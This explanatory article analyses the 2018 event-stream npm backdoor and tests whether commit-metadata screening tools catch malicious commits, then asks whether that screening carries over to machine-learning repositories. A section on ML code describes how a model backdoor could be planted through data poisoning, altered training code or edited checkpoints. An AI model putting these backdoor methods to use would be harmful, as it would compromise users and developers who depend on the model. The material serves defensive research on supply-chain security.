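# The event-stream backdoor and insider sabotage of AI training code: does commit-metadata screening transfer to machine learning repositories?

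## What happened in the event-stream backdoor?

The event-stream backdoor was a 2018 software supply-chain attack that targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet, through code it relied on. That code was event-stream, a small free JavaScript package whose author had lost interest in it and handed it to a stranger who offered to help. The stranger made some useful changes, then made event-stream depend on a second package. Just under four weeks later, a new version of the second package included code for stealing wallet keys.

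The stranger had the owner's permission to change and publish the code, so this was an insider attack, meaning one by someone who does harm with access that others legitimately gave them. Because the project was public, its history still shows the author, time and list of files for each change. Researchers have since built tools that use only this metadata, not the code itself, to flag whatever is unusual for the project or the author. Whether such screening could also protect AI training code depends a good deal on what was visible in the metadata in a case like this one, and when.

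### A package that Copay never chose

event-stream is a toolkit for working with streams, data that a program handles piece by piece as it arrives. Dominic Tarr wrote it around 2011 and kept its source code in a repository on the website GitHub. A repository is a project folder together with its full history. Each entry in the history is a commit: one recorded change, with its author, its time, a short message and the list of files it touched. Everything in that record except the content of the changed code is the commit's metadata.

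People who use event-stream usually install it as a package, a ready-to-use bundle of code, rather than taking it from the repository. Packages come from a registry, a public catalogue of packages. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, run in 2018 by a company of the same name. Publishing to npm is a separate step from committing to GitHub, and at the time npm did not require published code to match the code on GitHub, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. The attack depended on the lack of such a rule.

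A package that a program needs in order to work is called a dependency, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. In *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), the security company Snyk counted 3,931 packages that used event-stream. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), is the fullest academic account and puts event-stream's downloads at about two million a week. Copay used a package called npm-run-all, which used ps-tree, which used event-stream. The software consultant Wayne traced that chain in *STAMPing on event-stream* and counted approximately 2,700 dependencies in Copay, with very roughly 1,700 people in charge of them.

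### The handover

By 2018 Tarr had no stake in event-stream. He had written two replacements for it and had more than 400 other packages. In an interview for a software podcast, Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, he said he was basically ignoring it. Then someone emailed him to say they found the package useful and could spend a few hours a week on it. It was the first such offer he had received, and he accepted eagerly.

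The sender used the username right9ctrl. Arvanitis and colleagues can only date the approach to between 5 August and 4 September 2018; Tarr remembered it as the start of September. right9ctrl also proposed adding a function called flatmap. Another user had asked about it in 2015, and Tarr had said then that he would welcome it. Snyk speculates that the attacker got the idea from that public exchange. Tarr gave right9ctrl permission to commit to the repository and full publishing rights on npm. He also tried to transfer the repository, but GitHub blocked the transfer because right9ctrl already had a copy of it, so all the later commits went into Tarr's repository.

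Many people blamed Tarr afterwards. He replied in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018) that sharing such rights had been a widespread practice since the early days of npm, that he got nothing for maintaining a popular package, and that right9ctrl had looked like "someone who was actually trying to help me". It is hard to see what he could have checked. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 also involved a plausible, patient helper.

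### The September commits

right9ctrl began with chores. On 4 and 5 September the new maintainer upgraded some dependencies, added usage examples, removed a stray space from one of them, updated the readme file and published version 3.3.5. All of this was harmless. Arvanitis and colleagues suppose that its purpose was to win Tarr's trust.

The key commit, made on 9 September, added a package named flatmap-stream to event-stream's dependencies. It changed four files, and its message was "add flat map". Version 3.3.6 of event-stream, with the new dependency, went out on npm the same day. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that a screening tool later flagged the commit from its metadata.

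flatmap-stream itself was five weeks old. A user calling themselves Antonio Macias had published it on npm on 5 August, and at this point it did what its name promised and nothing else. Snyk describes that version as non-malicious. The news site SiliconANGLE likewise reports that event-stream 3.3.6 first shipped with a benign module, "seemingly as a test to see if anyone would notice".

So the dependency was harmless when right9ctrl committed it on 9 September. A reviewer could have read every line of the commit and of flatmap-stream and approved both. The change was odd because someone who had been a maintainer for only a few days had made one of the most widely used packages on npm depend on a new package from an unknown author. The commit's metadata showed part of this, such as who made the change and which files it touched, but a reviewer would have had to look up the age of flatmap-stream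 on npm. Later research calls the commit malicious, but that is a judgement about intent that became possible only in hindsight.

A version range turned the harmless dependency into a dangerous one. npm version numbers have three parts: the first goes up for a change that may break programs relying on the package, the second for a new feature, and the third for a small fix. A developer adding a dependency can name an exact version or a range. right9ctrl named a range that started at flatmap-stream 0.1.0 and included later compatible releases. Ranges are normal and mostly useful because they let programs receive bug fixes automatically, but they also let the owner of a dependency change what a program does without any commit to that program.

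On 16 September right9ctrl removed flatmap-stream and published the result as event-stream 4.0.0. This did not protect users of the older 3.3 versions, because 3.3.6, which included flatmap-stream, remained in the registry. Copay received event-stream through the package ps-tree, which accepted only versions beginning with 3.3, so 3.3.6 was still the newest release ps-tree could use. The last sign of right9ctrl in the repository is a 20 September commit that added some search keywords.

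### The October release

On 5 October, flatmap-stream 0.1.1 appeared on npm. SecurityWeek's *Cryptocurrency-Stealing Code Distributed via Popular Library* (2018) names hugeglass as the publishing account. This version contained the payload, the part of a malicious change that does the harm. New installations of event-stream 3.3.6 began fetching it because it fell within the version range that right9ctrl had set.

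Event-stream's repository did not change that day, and it never contained the payload. By then, flatmap-stream was no longer mentioned in the current code, only in the history, in the commits of 9 and 16 September. Checking flatmap-stream's own public source would not have helped either, because CNCF TAG Security found nothing malicious in the files on GitHub. The extra code was only in the npm package, in a minified file. Minified code is shortened to as few characters as possible so that it downloads faster, which makes it very hard to read even when it is harmless.

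A person or tool examining the code or metadata in event-stream's repository could have flagged the new dependency in September, but could not have found the theft code in October because there was no new commit to examine.

### What the payload did

npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) and the analysis by Arvanitis and colleagues agree on the main mechanism. The payload came in three stages, the later two encrypted. The first stage ran in any program that loaded the package. It tried to decrypt the rest, and the key it used was the short description that every JavaScript application carries of itself. Only Copay's description fitted. Everywhere else the attempt failed without an error message and the payload did nothing more.

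Inside Copay, the second stage acted only when developers built a release version of the app for phones or desktop computers. It then added the third stage, which did the stealing, to the finished app. The third stage therefore ran on customers' devices and was absent from the developers' test builds. It checked each account's balance. If the balance was above 100 bitcoin, or 1,000 units of the related currency Bitcoin Cash, it sent the account's private keys, the secret numbers that let their holder spend the money, to a server in Kuala Lumpur. According to Arvanitis and colleagues' detailed reading of the code, it sent other account details to the server whatever the balance.

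The attack reached many users but had a very narrow target. Snyk reports 8 million downloads before the discovery and CNCF TAG Security reports more than 12 million, though the larger figure seems to count every weekly download of event-stream regardless of version. The malicious code had no effect on nearly all of these users. The attacker could have harmed far more people, and more seriously, but would presumably have been noticed sooner.

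BitPay, the company behind Copay, confirmed that it had released the malicious code to the public in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0, after first saying that no affected build had gone out. How the code got into Copay is a little unclear. Wayne traces it to 25 September, when Copay's developers accidentally updated all their npm dependencies while trying to upgrade one, and says they released the result on 1 October. But the malicious version of flatmap-stream did not exist until 5 October. If Wayne's dates are right, the September update could only have brought in the harmless version, and the payload must have arrived in a later installation or build.

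Sources also disagree about whether anyone lost money. Arvanitis and colleagues write that the attack succeeded and directly affected several users. Tarr, speaking soon after the event, believed it had failed completely. In a blog post at the time, quoted by SecurityWeek, BitPay wrote that it was still investigating whether anyone had exploited the code against Copay users. None of these accounts names a victim or gives an amount lost.

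### How it came to light

The payload's first stage, which ran everywhere, called a decryption function that the makers of Node.js had marked as deprecated, or due for retirement. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, prints a warning when a program uses such a function. On 29 October a developer named Jayden Seric reported an unexpected warning of this kind in nodemon, a programming tool that depended on event-stream by way of other packages. A package for handling streams has no reason to decrypt anything, but it still took three weeks for someone to work out where the warning came from.

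Ayrton Sparling, known on GitHub as FallingSnow, opened a public issue in the event-stream repository on 20 November asking why right9ctrl had access to it. The abstract of the paper by Arvanitis and colleagues dates the public announcement to 5 October, but that was the date of the malicious release, and the timeline inside the paper gives the later date. The story spread widely on 26 November, and that day npm removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 from the registry and took control of event-stream. npm says its security team heard of the problem that morning, but Wayne found that people had written to npm's support address by 22 November at the latest, and suggests that Thanksgiving explains some of the delay.

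Tarr could not withdraw the bad version himself because he no longer had publishing rights to event-stream. A few weeks after the handover, he had given up his rights to some 340 old packages that he no longer wanted to be responsible for. He removed himself from those that already had another active publisher, including event-stream, which seemed to be in good hands. He told Changelog that if he had kept his rights, he would have withdrawn the bad version as soon as the issue appeared, and the affair would probably never have made the news.

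The malicious version was available for 52 days, and a runtime warning exposed it rather than review. Snyk thinks the code would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning. Copay's developers were badly placed to see the warning because their app ran on Electron, which doesn't show such messages unless a developer looks for them. Nobody in the supply chain had a clear duty to inspect event-stream. Wayne argues that auditing installed packages, as developers are usually advised to do, is a waste of time when there are 2,700 dependencies and nearly all of them are safe, and that nobody is still reading closely by the two-hundredth harmless update.

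Human inspection worked well once people knew where to look. Within about a week, volunteers had worked out most of the payload. One of them, known as maths22, identified the target by trying the descriptions of one npm package after another as the key until Copay's decrypted it. Before that, people had no reason to spend that effort on this package rather than on any of the other 2,699.

### Which defences might have stopped it

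Arvanitis and colleagues considered how each of the usual defences would have fared against the backdoor. They reasoned about the tools without testing them on the package, so their conclusions are informed opinion.

They doubt that conventional program analysis would have caught the backdoor. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, would have encountered large blocks of encrypted text and could have revealed little about them. Developers also tend to run it on the source code in the repository, which did not contain the payload. Dynamic analysis, which examines a program as it runs, would have shown normal behavior because the payload acted only in release versions of one wallet on the live bitcoin network. Tools that check dependencies against a list of known vulnerabilities could not have flagged the backdoor because nobody knew about it yet. Pinning, which means fixing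 each dependency to one exact version, might have delayed the attack, but Copay's developers could still have updated to the malicious version by hand.

BitPay still chose a form of pinning. It announced that, except for security patches, it would update the wallet's dependencies only with a new major version of the app, which usually gives reviewers more than a month before release. It also restricted the network addresses the app may contact. Wayne judges that the network restriction would have stopped this attack but not dependency attacks in general, because malicious code inside an app can do anything the app can do.

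The defences that Arvanitis and colleagues rate more highly don't try to recognise malice. The first is a sandbox around each library. A function that only transforms data doesn't need access to files, and a sandbox that denied it that access would probably have stopped the attack. Tarr made much the same argument in his interview. A sandbox around the whole application is more doubtful, since Copay as a whole did need such access. The second defence is debloating, which strips out code that a program never seems to use. It might have deleted the payload because the payload so rarely ran. The third observes what a library does with ordinary inputs and generates a clean replacement with the same behaviour. They think this would likely have worked, though Nikos Vasilakis, one of the paper's four authors, was also the lead author of the work that introduced the technique.

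Tarr suggested rebuilding each package from its public source and comparing the result, byte for byte, with what the registry delivers, a check the paper does not discuss. The two would have differed for flatmap-stream. He conceded that the comparison would not detect malicious code that is also in the public source.

All of these methods examine code or versions, not who made a change, how long that person had been around, or whether the change was normal for the project. Wayne raises the idea that npm could have told users when a package changed hands, but does not know how many pointless alerts that would produce, and notes that right9ctrl made several good changes before the bad one. In *the security risks of changing package owners*, npm considered a stricter rule under which new maintainers could publish only under a new major version number, so that existing users would not receive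 their releases automatically. But npm saw no easy way to define a handover, since projects add maintainers all the time, and under such a rule an urgent security fix could reach users labelled as a disruptive upgrade.

### Repositories for machine learning

The code behind AI models is also kept in repositories, with the same kind of commits and reliance on outside packages, so an attack like the one on event-stream is possible there without modification. But these projects also contain things that an ordinary JavaScript package does not.

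A machine learning model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Developers write training code that sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, computing its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. The examples come from a data pipeline, the programs and storage that collect, filter and deliver the training data. During training and at the end of it, the system saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint. To use the model, someone runs a model-loading script, which reads a checkpoint and prepares the model to take inputs. A harmful change could enter at any of these points. Some would be familiar attacks, such as a loading script that steals passwords from the machine it runs on.

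Others would aim at the model itself. A software backdoor exists somewhere as code, however well the attacker hides it, and once maths22 had the key, anyone could read what event-stream's payload was for. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only on certain inputs, much as the event-stream payload lay dormant until the right conditions arrived. But this behaviour is spread across the weights, and no line of code specifies the trigger or what happens next. An attacker might introduce it by data poisoning (adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves), by changing the training code, or by editing the checkpoint directly. The program that loads and runs the model can be free of malicious code.

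## How does metadata screening decide that a commit is suspicious?

Anomalicious, the screening tool that flagged the event-stream commit, compares each commit with the project's history, counts the ways in which the commit is unusual, and produces a report for the maintainers if the count is high enough. It does this without any description of malicious code. Gonzalez and colleagues built it at the Rochester Institute of Technology, Microsoft Research and GitHub. It does not depend on the programming language, so it would run on a machine learning repository without changes, but the usefulness of its alerts there would depend on what it counts.

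### What the tool collects

Anomalicious copies the repository and goes through its commits. It skips merge commits, which join two lines of development, so that every remaining commit except the first has exactly one predecessor to compare it with. For each commit, it stores the author, the message, the names and types of the files, and counts of what changed. For each file, it stores who has changed it and how often.

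The tool also fetches data from GitHub that is not in the commit log, such as the age of each author's account and what happened to their pull requests (changes they proposed for the project to accept). GitHub limits how many requests a program may send per hour, and partly for that reason a run took between 30 seconds and two hours per repository.

The tool uses these records to compute five factors: the size and shape of the change, whether it touches sensitive files, the author's history with those files, any rejected pull requests, and whether the author seems trustworthy. Gonzalez and colleagues don't claim that any single factor can identify a malicious commit.

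### When is a change unusually large?

The tool measures seven properties of each commit: lines added, lines removed, files added, files removed, files modified, files renamed, and the number of different file types involved. For each property it works out the mean over the whole project and, separately, the mean for each author. A value x is an outlier if it lies at least two standard deviations from the mean:

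|x − μ| ≥ 2σ

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically stray from their average.

The project's baseline and the author's baseline can give different results. In an invented example from Shree's *Can You Trust the Commit?*, a 2,000-line commit stands out in a project where 20 lines is typical, but not for an author who typically writes 1,500.

Gonzalez and colleagues tried this test on repositories of different sizes and settled on a minimum of five commits. Five is also the mathematical minimum if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of values. Among n values, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. With four commits the limit is about 1.7, which is too low for any value to count as an outlier, and with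 five it is exactly 2. For the same reason, an author with four or fewer commits cannot have one that is an outlier by their own standard, so their commits can only be usefully compared with the project's baseline.

Two standard deviations is a crude threshold for commit metadata. Most commits are tiny and a few are enormous, and one enormous commit can raise the standard deviation so much that merely large ones look normal. In *Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Commits in Software Repositories*, Soveizi, Candeias and colleagues (2025) object that standard-deviation thresholds assume a bell-shaped distribution, which commit metadata rarely have. They tried three algorithms that need no fixed rules. The most reliable was isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the commits into groups at random and treats a commit as anomalous if it tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

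Someone still has to choose how many commits to flag, and the researchers chose about 1%. One of their five test projects is listed as Tfjs, presumably TensorFlow.js, a JavaScript machine learning library. That makes the study a rare trial of metadata screening on machine learning code, although the researchers were looking for unusual commits in general, not malicious ones.

### Which files, and whose?

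Anomalicious recognises sensitive files by their extensions. The default list has 15, including .json, .xml, .yml, .toml, .jar, .bin and .exe. Most are for configuration, build or binary files. Gonzalez and colleagues started with Octopus Scanner in mind, malware that spread by altering the build files of projects in the programming tool NetBeans, and then widened the list to cover other attacks.

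Every .json file counts as sensitive because of its extension, including package.json, which lists a JavaScript project's dependencies. Ordinary JavaScript and Python source files do not count. Users can change the list of sensitive extensions or name individual files.

The tool also considers whether the author has any business with a file. It defines ownership as a simple fraction:

ownership = the author's commits to the file ÷ all commits to the file

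A file's owner is whoever made the largest share of its commits, and ties are possible. A "majority contributor" is anyone else whose share is at least a set fraction of the owner's, by default half. The name is slightly misleading, because if the owner made 20% of a file's commits, somebody with 10% qualifies. The tool also records when an author changes a file for the first time, which happens constantly in healthy projects and means little by itself. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of someone who has made 1% of the past changes to a configuration file and now makes an unusually large addition to it. The addition might be harmless, but it would be reasonable to ask why this person made it.

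The tool counts it against a commit if the commit belongs to a pull request that the project closed without accepting, but no pull request can count in a commit's favour. Gonzalez and colleagues did not use accepted pull requests, or the absence of a pull request, as signals because projects differ too much in how they use pull requests. They reconsidered after reading the commits that the tool flagged in AngularJS, a popular framework for building websites. Half of those commits mentioned an accepted pull request or a reported issue, which helped a great deal in working out the author's intent. The researchers suggest that a better tool would also weigh evidence in a commit's favour.

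Contributor trust is the most complicated factor. Anomalicious labels each author trusted or untrusted by applying seven smaller rules, and an author breaks one of these rules if:

- the tool cannot identify their GitHub username
- their GitHub account is new
- they have made few other commits to the project
- this commit is their first
- they made a large share of their commits on a single day
- they made their first commit only recently
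- the project rejected a large share of their pull requests

In the published settings, "recently" means within seven days and a "large share" means half or more. Authors who break at least half of the trust rules are labeled untrusted. This label is one of several factors in the main decision, so the tool doesn't flag newcomers merely for being new. It also doesn't exempt trusted authors, since attackers often work through stolen accounts.

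### Seven rules and a fraction

The main decision has seven rules of its own. A commit breaks a rule if:

1. It changes at least a set number of sensitive files. One is enough in the published settings.
2. It is not the author's first commit, and the author has never touched a set share of its files before.
3. It is not the author's first commit, and the author is neither owner nor majority contributor for a set share of its files (75% in the published settings).
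4. It adds an unusually large number of files and touches none that the author owns or has contributed much to.
5. A set share of its change properties are outliers.
6. Its author is untrusted.
7. It has links to at least a set number of rejected pull requests.

Some rules don't apply to some commits. It makes no sense, for instance, to hold an author's lack of history with a file against their very first commit. The tool leaves such rules out and calculates

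score = rules broken ÷ rules counted

Metadata screening flags a commit if its score reaches a threshold. Every rule has the same weight, so an untrusted author counts as much as a changed .json file. One broken rule out of six or seven is never enough to reach either of the thresholds that Gonzalez and colleagues used.

For 100 ordinary npm projects, the researchers wanted few alerts, so they tried eight combinations of settings and kept the one that flagged the smallest share of commits, which had a threshold of 0.5. For 15 repositories with known malicious commits, including event-stream, they again tried several settings and chose a threshold of 0.33 as a balance between finding those commits and flagging few others. They therefore chose the lower threshold knowing which commits were malicious, information that a project adopting the tool would not have.

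### Scoring the event-stream commit

Gonzalez and colleagues reproduce the tool's report on the 9 September commit that added flatmap-stream. The tool labelled the author trusted. It marked two of the commit's four files as sensitive: package.json and package-lock.json, npm's automatically generated record of exact dependency versions. It also found three properties that were unusual for this author.

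| Property | This commit | Author's average |
|---|---|---|
| Files modified | 3 | 1.31 |
| Files in the commit | 4 | 1.69 |
| Different file types | 3 | 1.19 |

The commit therefore broke two rules, those on sensitive files and on outliers. The report gives its score as 33.33%, which implies that six rules counted:

2 ÷ 6 = 0.3333

That is just above the 0.33 threshold for the malware set but below the 0.5 threshold for ordinary npm projects. If all seven rules had counted, the two broken rules would have come to 28.57%, and the tool would not have flagged the commit.

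Under the npm settings, the commit would have fallen further below the 0.5 threshold than its score of 0.33 suggests, because those settings also require more outliers. Half of a commit's change properties must be unusual before it breaks the outlier rule, compared with 40% under the malware settings. Three of this commit's seven properties were unusual, or about 43%, so it would have broken only the rule on sensitive files and scored one out of six, or 16.67%.

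The commit changed four files, which is small by most standards, but it stood out because the author's other commits, including the September chores, were even smaller. The tool had no information about flatmap-stream's age or publisher, so the score would have been identical if right9ctrl had added a well-known, harmless package in the same way, changing the same files.

The result also depends partly on hindsight, because Anomalicious computes its averages over a project's entire history, including commits made after the one it is evaluating. The averages in the report fit an author with 16 commits, the same number that ecosyste.ms, a site with statistics on open-source packages, lists for event-stream's second most active committer. But by 9 September, right9ctrl had made only a handful of commits.

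The trust label has the same problem. The tool measures the age of an account and the time since the author's first commit as of the day of the analysis, not the day of the commit. On 9 September, right9ctrl's first commit was less than a week old, which would have broken one of the trust rules. It no longer broke that rule when Gonzalez and colleagues ran the tool about two years later. One more broken trust rule might not have changed the label, but if it had, the commit would have broken three of the six main rules and scored 50%.

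Gonzalez and colleagues saw this effect in another repository, where the tool flagged the project's first commit because it differed from later ones. They suggest comparing each commit only with older ones. A project that ran the tool on every new commit would automatically be limited to older commits, but would have less history to judge a newcomer by.

### Grading commits by degree

Several earlier tools looked for unusual commits for reasons other than security. *Identifying unusual commits on GitHub* (Goyal, Ferreira and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector meant to help developers who receive dozens of notifications a day and cannot read them all. The detector gives each commit a set of scores between 0 and 1 instead of marking rules as broken or unbroken. It covers ten characteristics, which concern the size of the change, the length of the message, the time of day and the types of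 file. For most of these, it builds one profile of the project and one of each developer with more than 20 earlier commits.

The size score comes from a curve fitted to the project's past commits:

F(x) = 1 − (α/x)^β

Here x is the size of the commit, and the fitting procedure chooses α and β, which were about 2.56 and 0.44 for the Node.js repository. The curve rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly, which suits data with many small values and a few huge ones. In Node.js, a commit of 600,000 lines scores 0.9957 and one of 6 million lines scores 0.9984, so the larger commit scores higher even when both are very large.

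The detector scores a commit's time of day as 1 − p^0.2181, where p is the share of past commits made around the same hour. The exponent makes the score 0.5 for an hour with exactly one twenty-fourth of the commits. In the Atom text editor project, only 0.7% of commits came at around 10 a.m. Universal Time, so a commit at that hour scores 0.67.

The detector also gives a commit a higher score if it touches a rare file type. Only 0.1% of Node.js commits touched a Ruby file, so a commit that touches one scores 0.999. Unusual combinations of file types are scored too. JavaScript files appeared in 49% of Node.js commits and Markdown documents in 12%, but the two appeared together in only 4%. A commit with both therefore scores 1 − 0.04/0.12, or 0.67.

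Goyal and colleagues combine any two scores a and b with the formula

a ⊕ b = a + b − ab

Scores of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, combine to 0.9. The result is never lower than the higher of the two, so a commit's ordinary features cannot offset an unusual one, as they can in Anomalicious, where each counted rule that the commit doesn't break lowers the fraction. However, many middling scores would combine to nearly 1. To prevent this, the detector shrinks each score before combining them, turning 0.95 into 0.18 and 0.999 into 0.37.

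If a developer has too few commits for a profile, the detector uses 0.5, the score of an average commit. On 9 September, right9ctrl would have had too few.

Goyal and colleagues asked 173 GitHub users to rate commits from a project they knew. The users' own sense of what was unusual agreed poorly with the detector's scores, with a correlation of only 0.12 (1 is perfect agreement). But many users changed their minds about a commit when they saw an explanation of why it was statistically odd. For the highest-scoring commits, they raised their ratings of importance more often than they lowered them. Because of this finding, Gonzalez and colleagues made Anomalicious list every broken rule along with the numbers behind it.

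### Learning what normal development looks like

People who write screening rules by hand must already have some idea of what an attack looks like, and better statistics won't remove this weakness. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), for example, takes behaviours that earlier writing about the XZ Utils backdoor had identified as odd, turns them into database queries, and runs them on XZ Utils and a control group of similar projects. These queries may well find another attack like the one on XZ Utils, but there is less reason to expect them to find a different kind.

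Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of Anomalicious in *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories* and try to do without rules. They represent a project's history as a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by links. The nodes are developers, commits, files, methods (named blocks of code within a file) and branches (parallel lines of development). Links run from each developer to their commits, from each commit to the next one and to the files and methods it changed, and from each file to its methods. An attack spread over two commits, such as the 2021 backdoor in the programming language PHP, can leave a pattern in this graph even if neither commit is very odd alone.

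Nodes and links also carry details. A developer has an account age and a number of commits, and a commit has a message and a time. Other details come from the code: the number of lines in a file, the complexity of each method, and measurements of how easy the changed code is to maintain. These code details are not strictly metadata, as Shree also points out. The graph does not contain the text of the code, but a program has to parse the code to produce these measurements, so the approach depends more on the programming language than Anomalicious does.

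A neural network then condenses each node and its surroundings into a list of numbers. It works in rounds, mixing each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. After one round, a commit's numbers can reflect the files and people directly linked to it, and after several rounds, more distant parts of the project.

The network first trains by compressing graphs and reconstructing them, which forces it to pick up their regularities. Ganz and colleagues then take the average of all the condensed nodes as a centre, c, and train the network further so that normal nodes end up close to it. A node's anomaly score is its distance from the centre,

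‖φ(x) − c‖

where φ(x) is the network's list of numbers for node x. They flag a commit if its distance exceeds a cut-off of one standard deviation.

This kind of training works better with a few examples of abnormal commits, but real backdoors are too scarce to use for it. Ganz and colleagues therefore made artificial examples in 90 projects, most of them npm packages. They copied commits and attached them to random developers, gave them the time or message of another commit, or scrambled their place in the graph. They also replaced the details of some nodes with those of the most dissimilar node they could find. During training, the network learns to move these fakes away from the centre. The fakes replace hand-written rules and are less restrictive, but people still chose them, and Ganz and colleagues say they do not represent every possible anomaly. The network was worst at detecting mismatched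 messages.

One detail of the design fits badly with its purpose. Ganz and colleagues introduce their method with the PHP backdoor, which an attacker committed in a maintainer's name at about 6 a.m., when that maintainer's previous 20 commits had all come after 6 p.m. But they encode the hour h as

½(1 − cos(2πh/24))

which rises from 0 at midnight to 1 at midday and falls back again. It gives 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. the same value. The network did flag the PHP commits, and the node that lay farthest out was the impersonated author of the second one, at three standard deviations from the centre.

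Because the network trains on many projects, it can evaluate even the first commit in a new repository, where Anomalicious has no history to compare it with. The network also flagged the event-stream commit, because the change to package.json was three standard deviations from the centre. Anomalicious singled out the same file by a very different method. It had package.json on a list, whereas the network detected only that the change was unusual. The distances show a reviewer where to look but not what is wrong, and a maintainer would probably find Anomalicious's rule-based report easier to act on.

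Gonzalez and colleagues did not release their code, so Ganz and colleagues wrote their own version of the Anomalicious rules for comparison. That version missed the event-stream commit. The commit had passed the original version's threshold by a third of a percentage point, so a small difference in settings or programming could explain the miss.

More recent work relies more on the code itself. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) describes a detector that tracks each author's style over time and ranks commits by how far they depart from it. The detector uses signals from both the code and the rest of the commit, and the paper calls code "a necessary anchor for detection". It is designed to catch impostors and stolen accounts, as in the PHP case, whereas right9ctrl was using their own account.

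## How many malicious commits has it caught, and with how many false alarms?

Researchers have tested metadata screening on fewer than 30 repositories with known malicious commits, and most of those are small projects infected by the same malware. In the main comparison, the best method found 15 of 19 malicious commits and the worst found 3.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commits that a tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged commits that are malicious. A tool can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision, because harmless commits vastly outnumber malicious ones and flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

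### A hundred ordinary projects

Gonzalez and colleagues first ran Anomalicious on 100 npm projects with no known malicious commits, to see how often it would raise an alert. Each project had at least 100 commits, with a median of 418 and a maximum of 18,603. The tool flagged under 5% of commits in 99 projects, under 2% in 86 and under 1% in 56. In a project of median size, 1% is about four alerts over its whole history, which few maintainers would mind.

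Nearly all of these alerts were presumably false, but nobody checked them all, so the percentages are only approximate false-positive rates. Gonzalez and colleagues read the 34 alerts for AngularJS, 0.38% of its 8,978 commits. Ten added or updated individual dependencies, the same kind of change as in event-stream. Others changed build tools, documentation or old settings files, and only five changed the framework's own source code. The researchers thought a maintainer would want to know about such commits, but they reported no malicious ones.

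This experiment could only show that the tool raises few alarms. A tool that never flagged anything would have had the best possible result, and the researchers had already picked the combination of settings that raised the fewest alarms out of eight.

### Fifteen infected repositories

Testing detection is harder because public examples are scarce. When people discover malware in a repository, they usually delete the repository or erase the malicious commits from its history. Gonzalez and colleagues found 15 repositories that still contained the malicious commits. Thirteen were infected with Octopus Scanner, malware that spreads through NetBeans projects, and the researchers found them by searching GitHub for a file the malware leaves behind. The other two were event-stream and minimap, an add-on for the Atom text editor. An employee of the software company Kite had inserted advertising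 into minimap.

Anomalicious found the malicious commit in 8 of the 15 repositories (53%), namely event-stream and seven of the Octopus Scanner cases. It missed the one in minimap even though it flagged 72 other commits there. Across all 15 repositories, it flagged 114 of 2,347 commits, so about 7% of the flagged commits were known to be malicious.

In two of the repositories, the tool also flagged the commits that removed the malware, because removing it changed the same sensitive files as adding it. In event-stream, the ten other flagged commits were ordinary reorganisations of the code or new dependencies.

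The 53% detection rate probably overstates the tool's performance. Octopus Scanner adds a .dat file and alters an .xml file, and both extensions are on the default list of sensitive files, which the researchers started with this malware in mind. As a result, 14 of the 15 malicious commits broke the rule on sensitive files. Six of the seven commits that the tool missed also broke this rule, so whether it caught a commit depended on what else was unusual about it.

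Gonzalez and colleagues also tuned the settings on the same 15 repositories, so the settings partly fit chance features of the sample and will usually do worse on new cases. The usual fix is to choose settings on one set of examples and measure performance on another, but 15 examples are hardly enough to split. The researchers call their results promising but preliminary.

The two experiments should also be kept separate. The paper's abstract puts the 53% beside a figure of under 1% of commits flagged in most repositories, but the lower figure comes from the npm projects, which were screened with stricter settings. With the looser settings that found eight malicious commits, the tool flagged 4.9% of all commits, and at least 3% in every repository where it flagged any. The stricter settings would have missed event-stream, and Gonzalez and colleagues do not report how many of the other seven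 malicious commits those settings would have caught.

### Nineteen repositories, four methods

Ganz and colleagues ran the larger test, on 6,656 commits from 19 repositories. They compared their graph method with their own version of the Anomalicious rules, the detector by Goyal and colleagues, and a one-class support vector machine, which is an older learning method. They gave the support vector machine the same data as the graph method, but without the links between people, commits and files.

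| Method | Malicious commits found | False-positive rate, per commit | False-positive rate, per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph method | 15 of 19 | 0.70% | 10.75% |
| One-class support vector machine | 13 of 19 | 24.57% | 37.95% |
| Anomalicious rules, rewritten | 5 of 19 | 3.96% | 9.77% |
| Goyal and colleagues' detector | 3 of 19 | 6.97% | 6.68% |

The per-commit average pools all the commits. The per-project average weights each repository's rate equally, so a student project with seven commits counts as much as minimap with 2,295. The graph method looks excellent by the per-commit average but mediocre by the per-project one. Ganz and colleagues give the per-commit figure, 0.7%, in their introduction. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) quotes the per-project figure, 10.75%, when it compares the graph method with its own detector.

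The per-commit figures are also inconsistent with the paper's results for individual repositories. The graph method had a false-positive rate of 3.23% on 1,284 commits from the Linux distribution Gentoo and 8.25% on 390 commits from PHP. That is more than 70 false alarms in two projects, but the per-commit rate of 0.70% would mean only 47 across all 19. Adding up the results for every repository gives about 154 false alarms, or 2.3%. The same calculation for the rewritten Anomalicious rules gives 7.8% instead of 3.96%. The graph method still performs much better, but its false-positive rate was probably about three times the headline figure.

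A bigger problem is that many of the repositories are small. Eleven of the 19 have 35 commits or fewer, and six of those have only one. All eleven are Octopus Scanner cases, and the graph method found every one.

A repository with one commit has no baseline of its own to compare that commit with. It also has no harmless commits, so a false alarm is impossible. A program that flagged every commit would score perfectly on all six of these repositories. The support vector machine behaved much like such a program, making 12 of its 13 finds in repositories where it flagged every commit.

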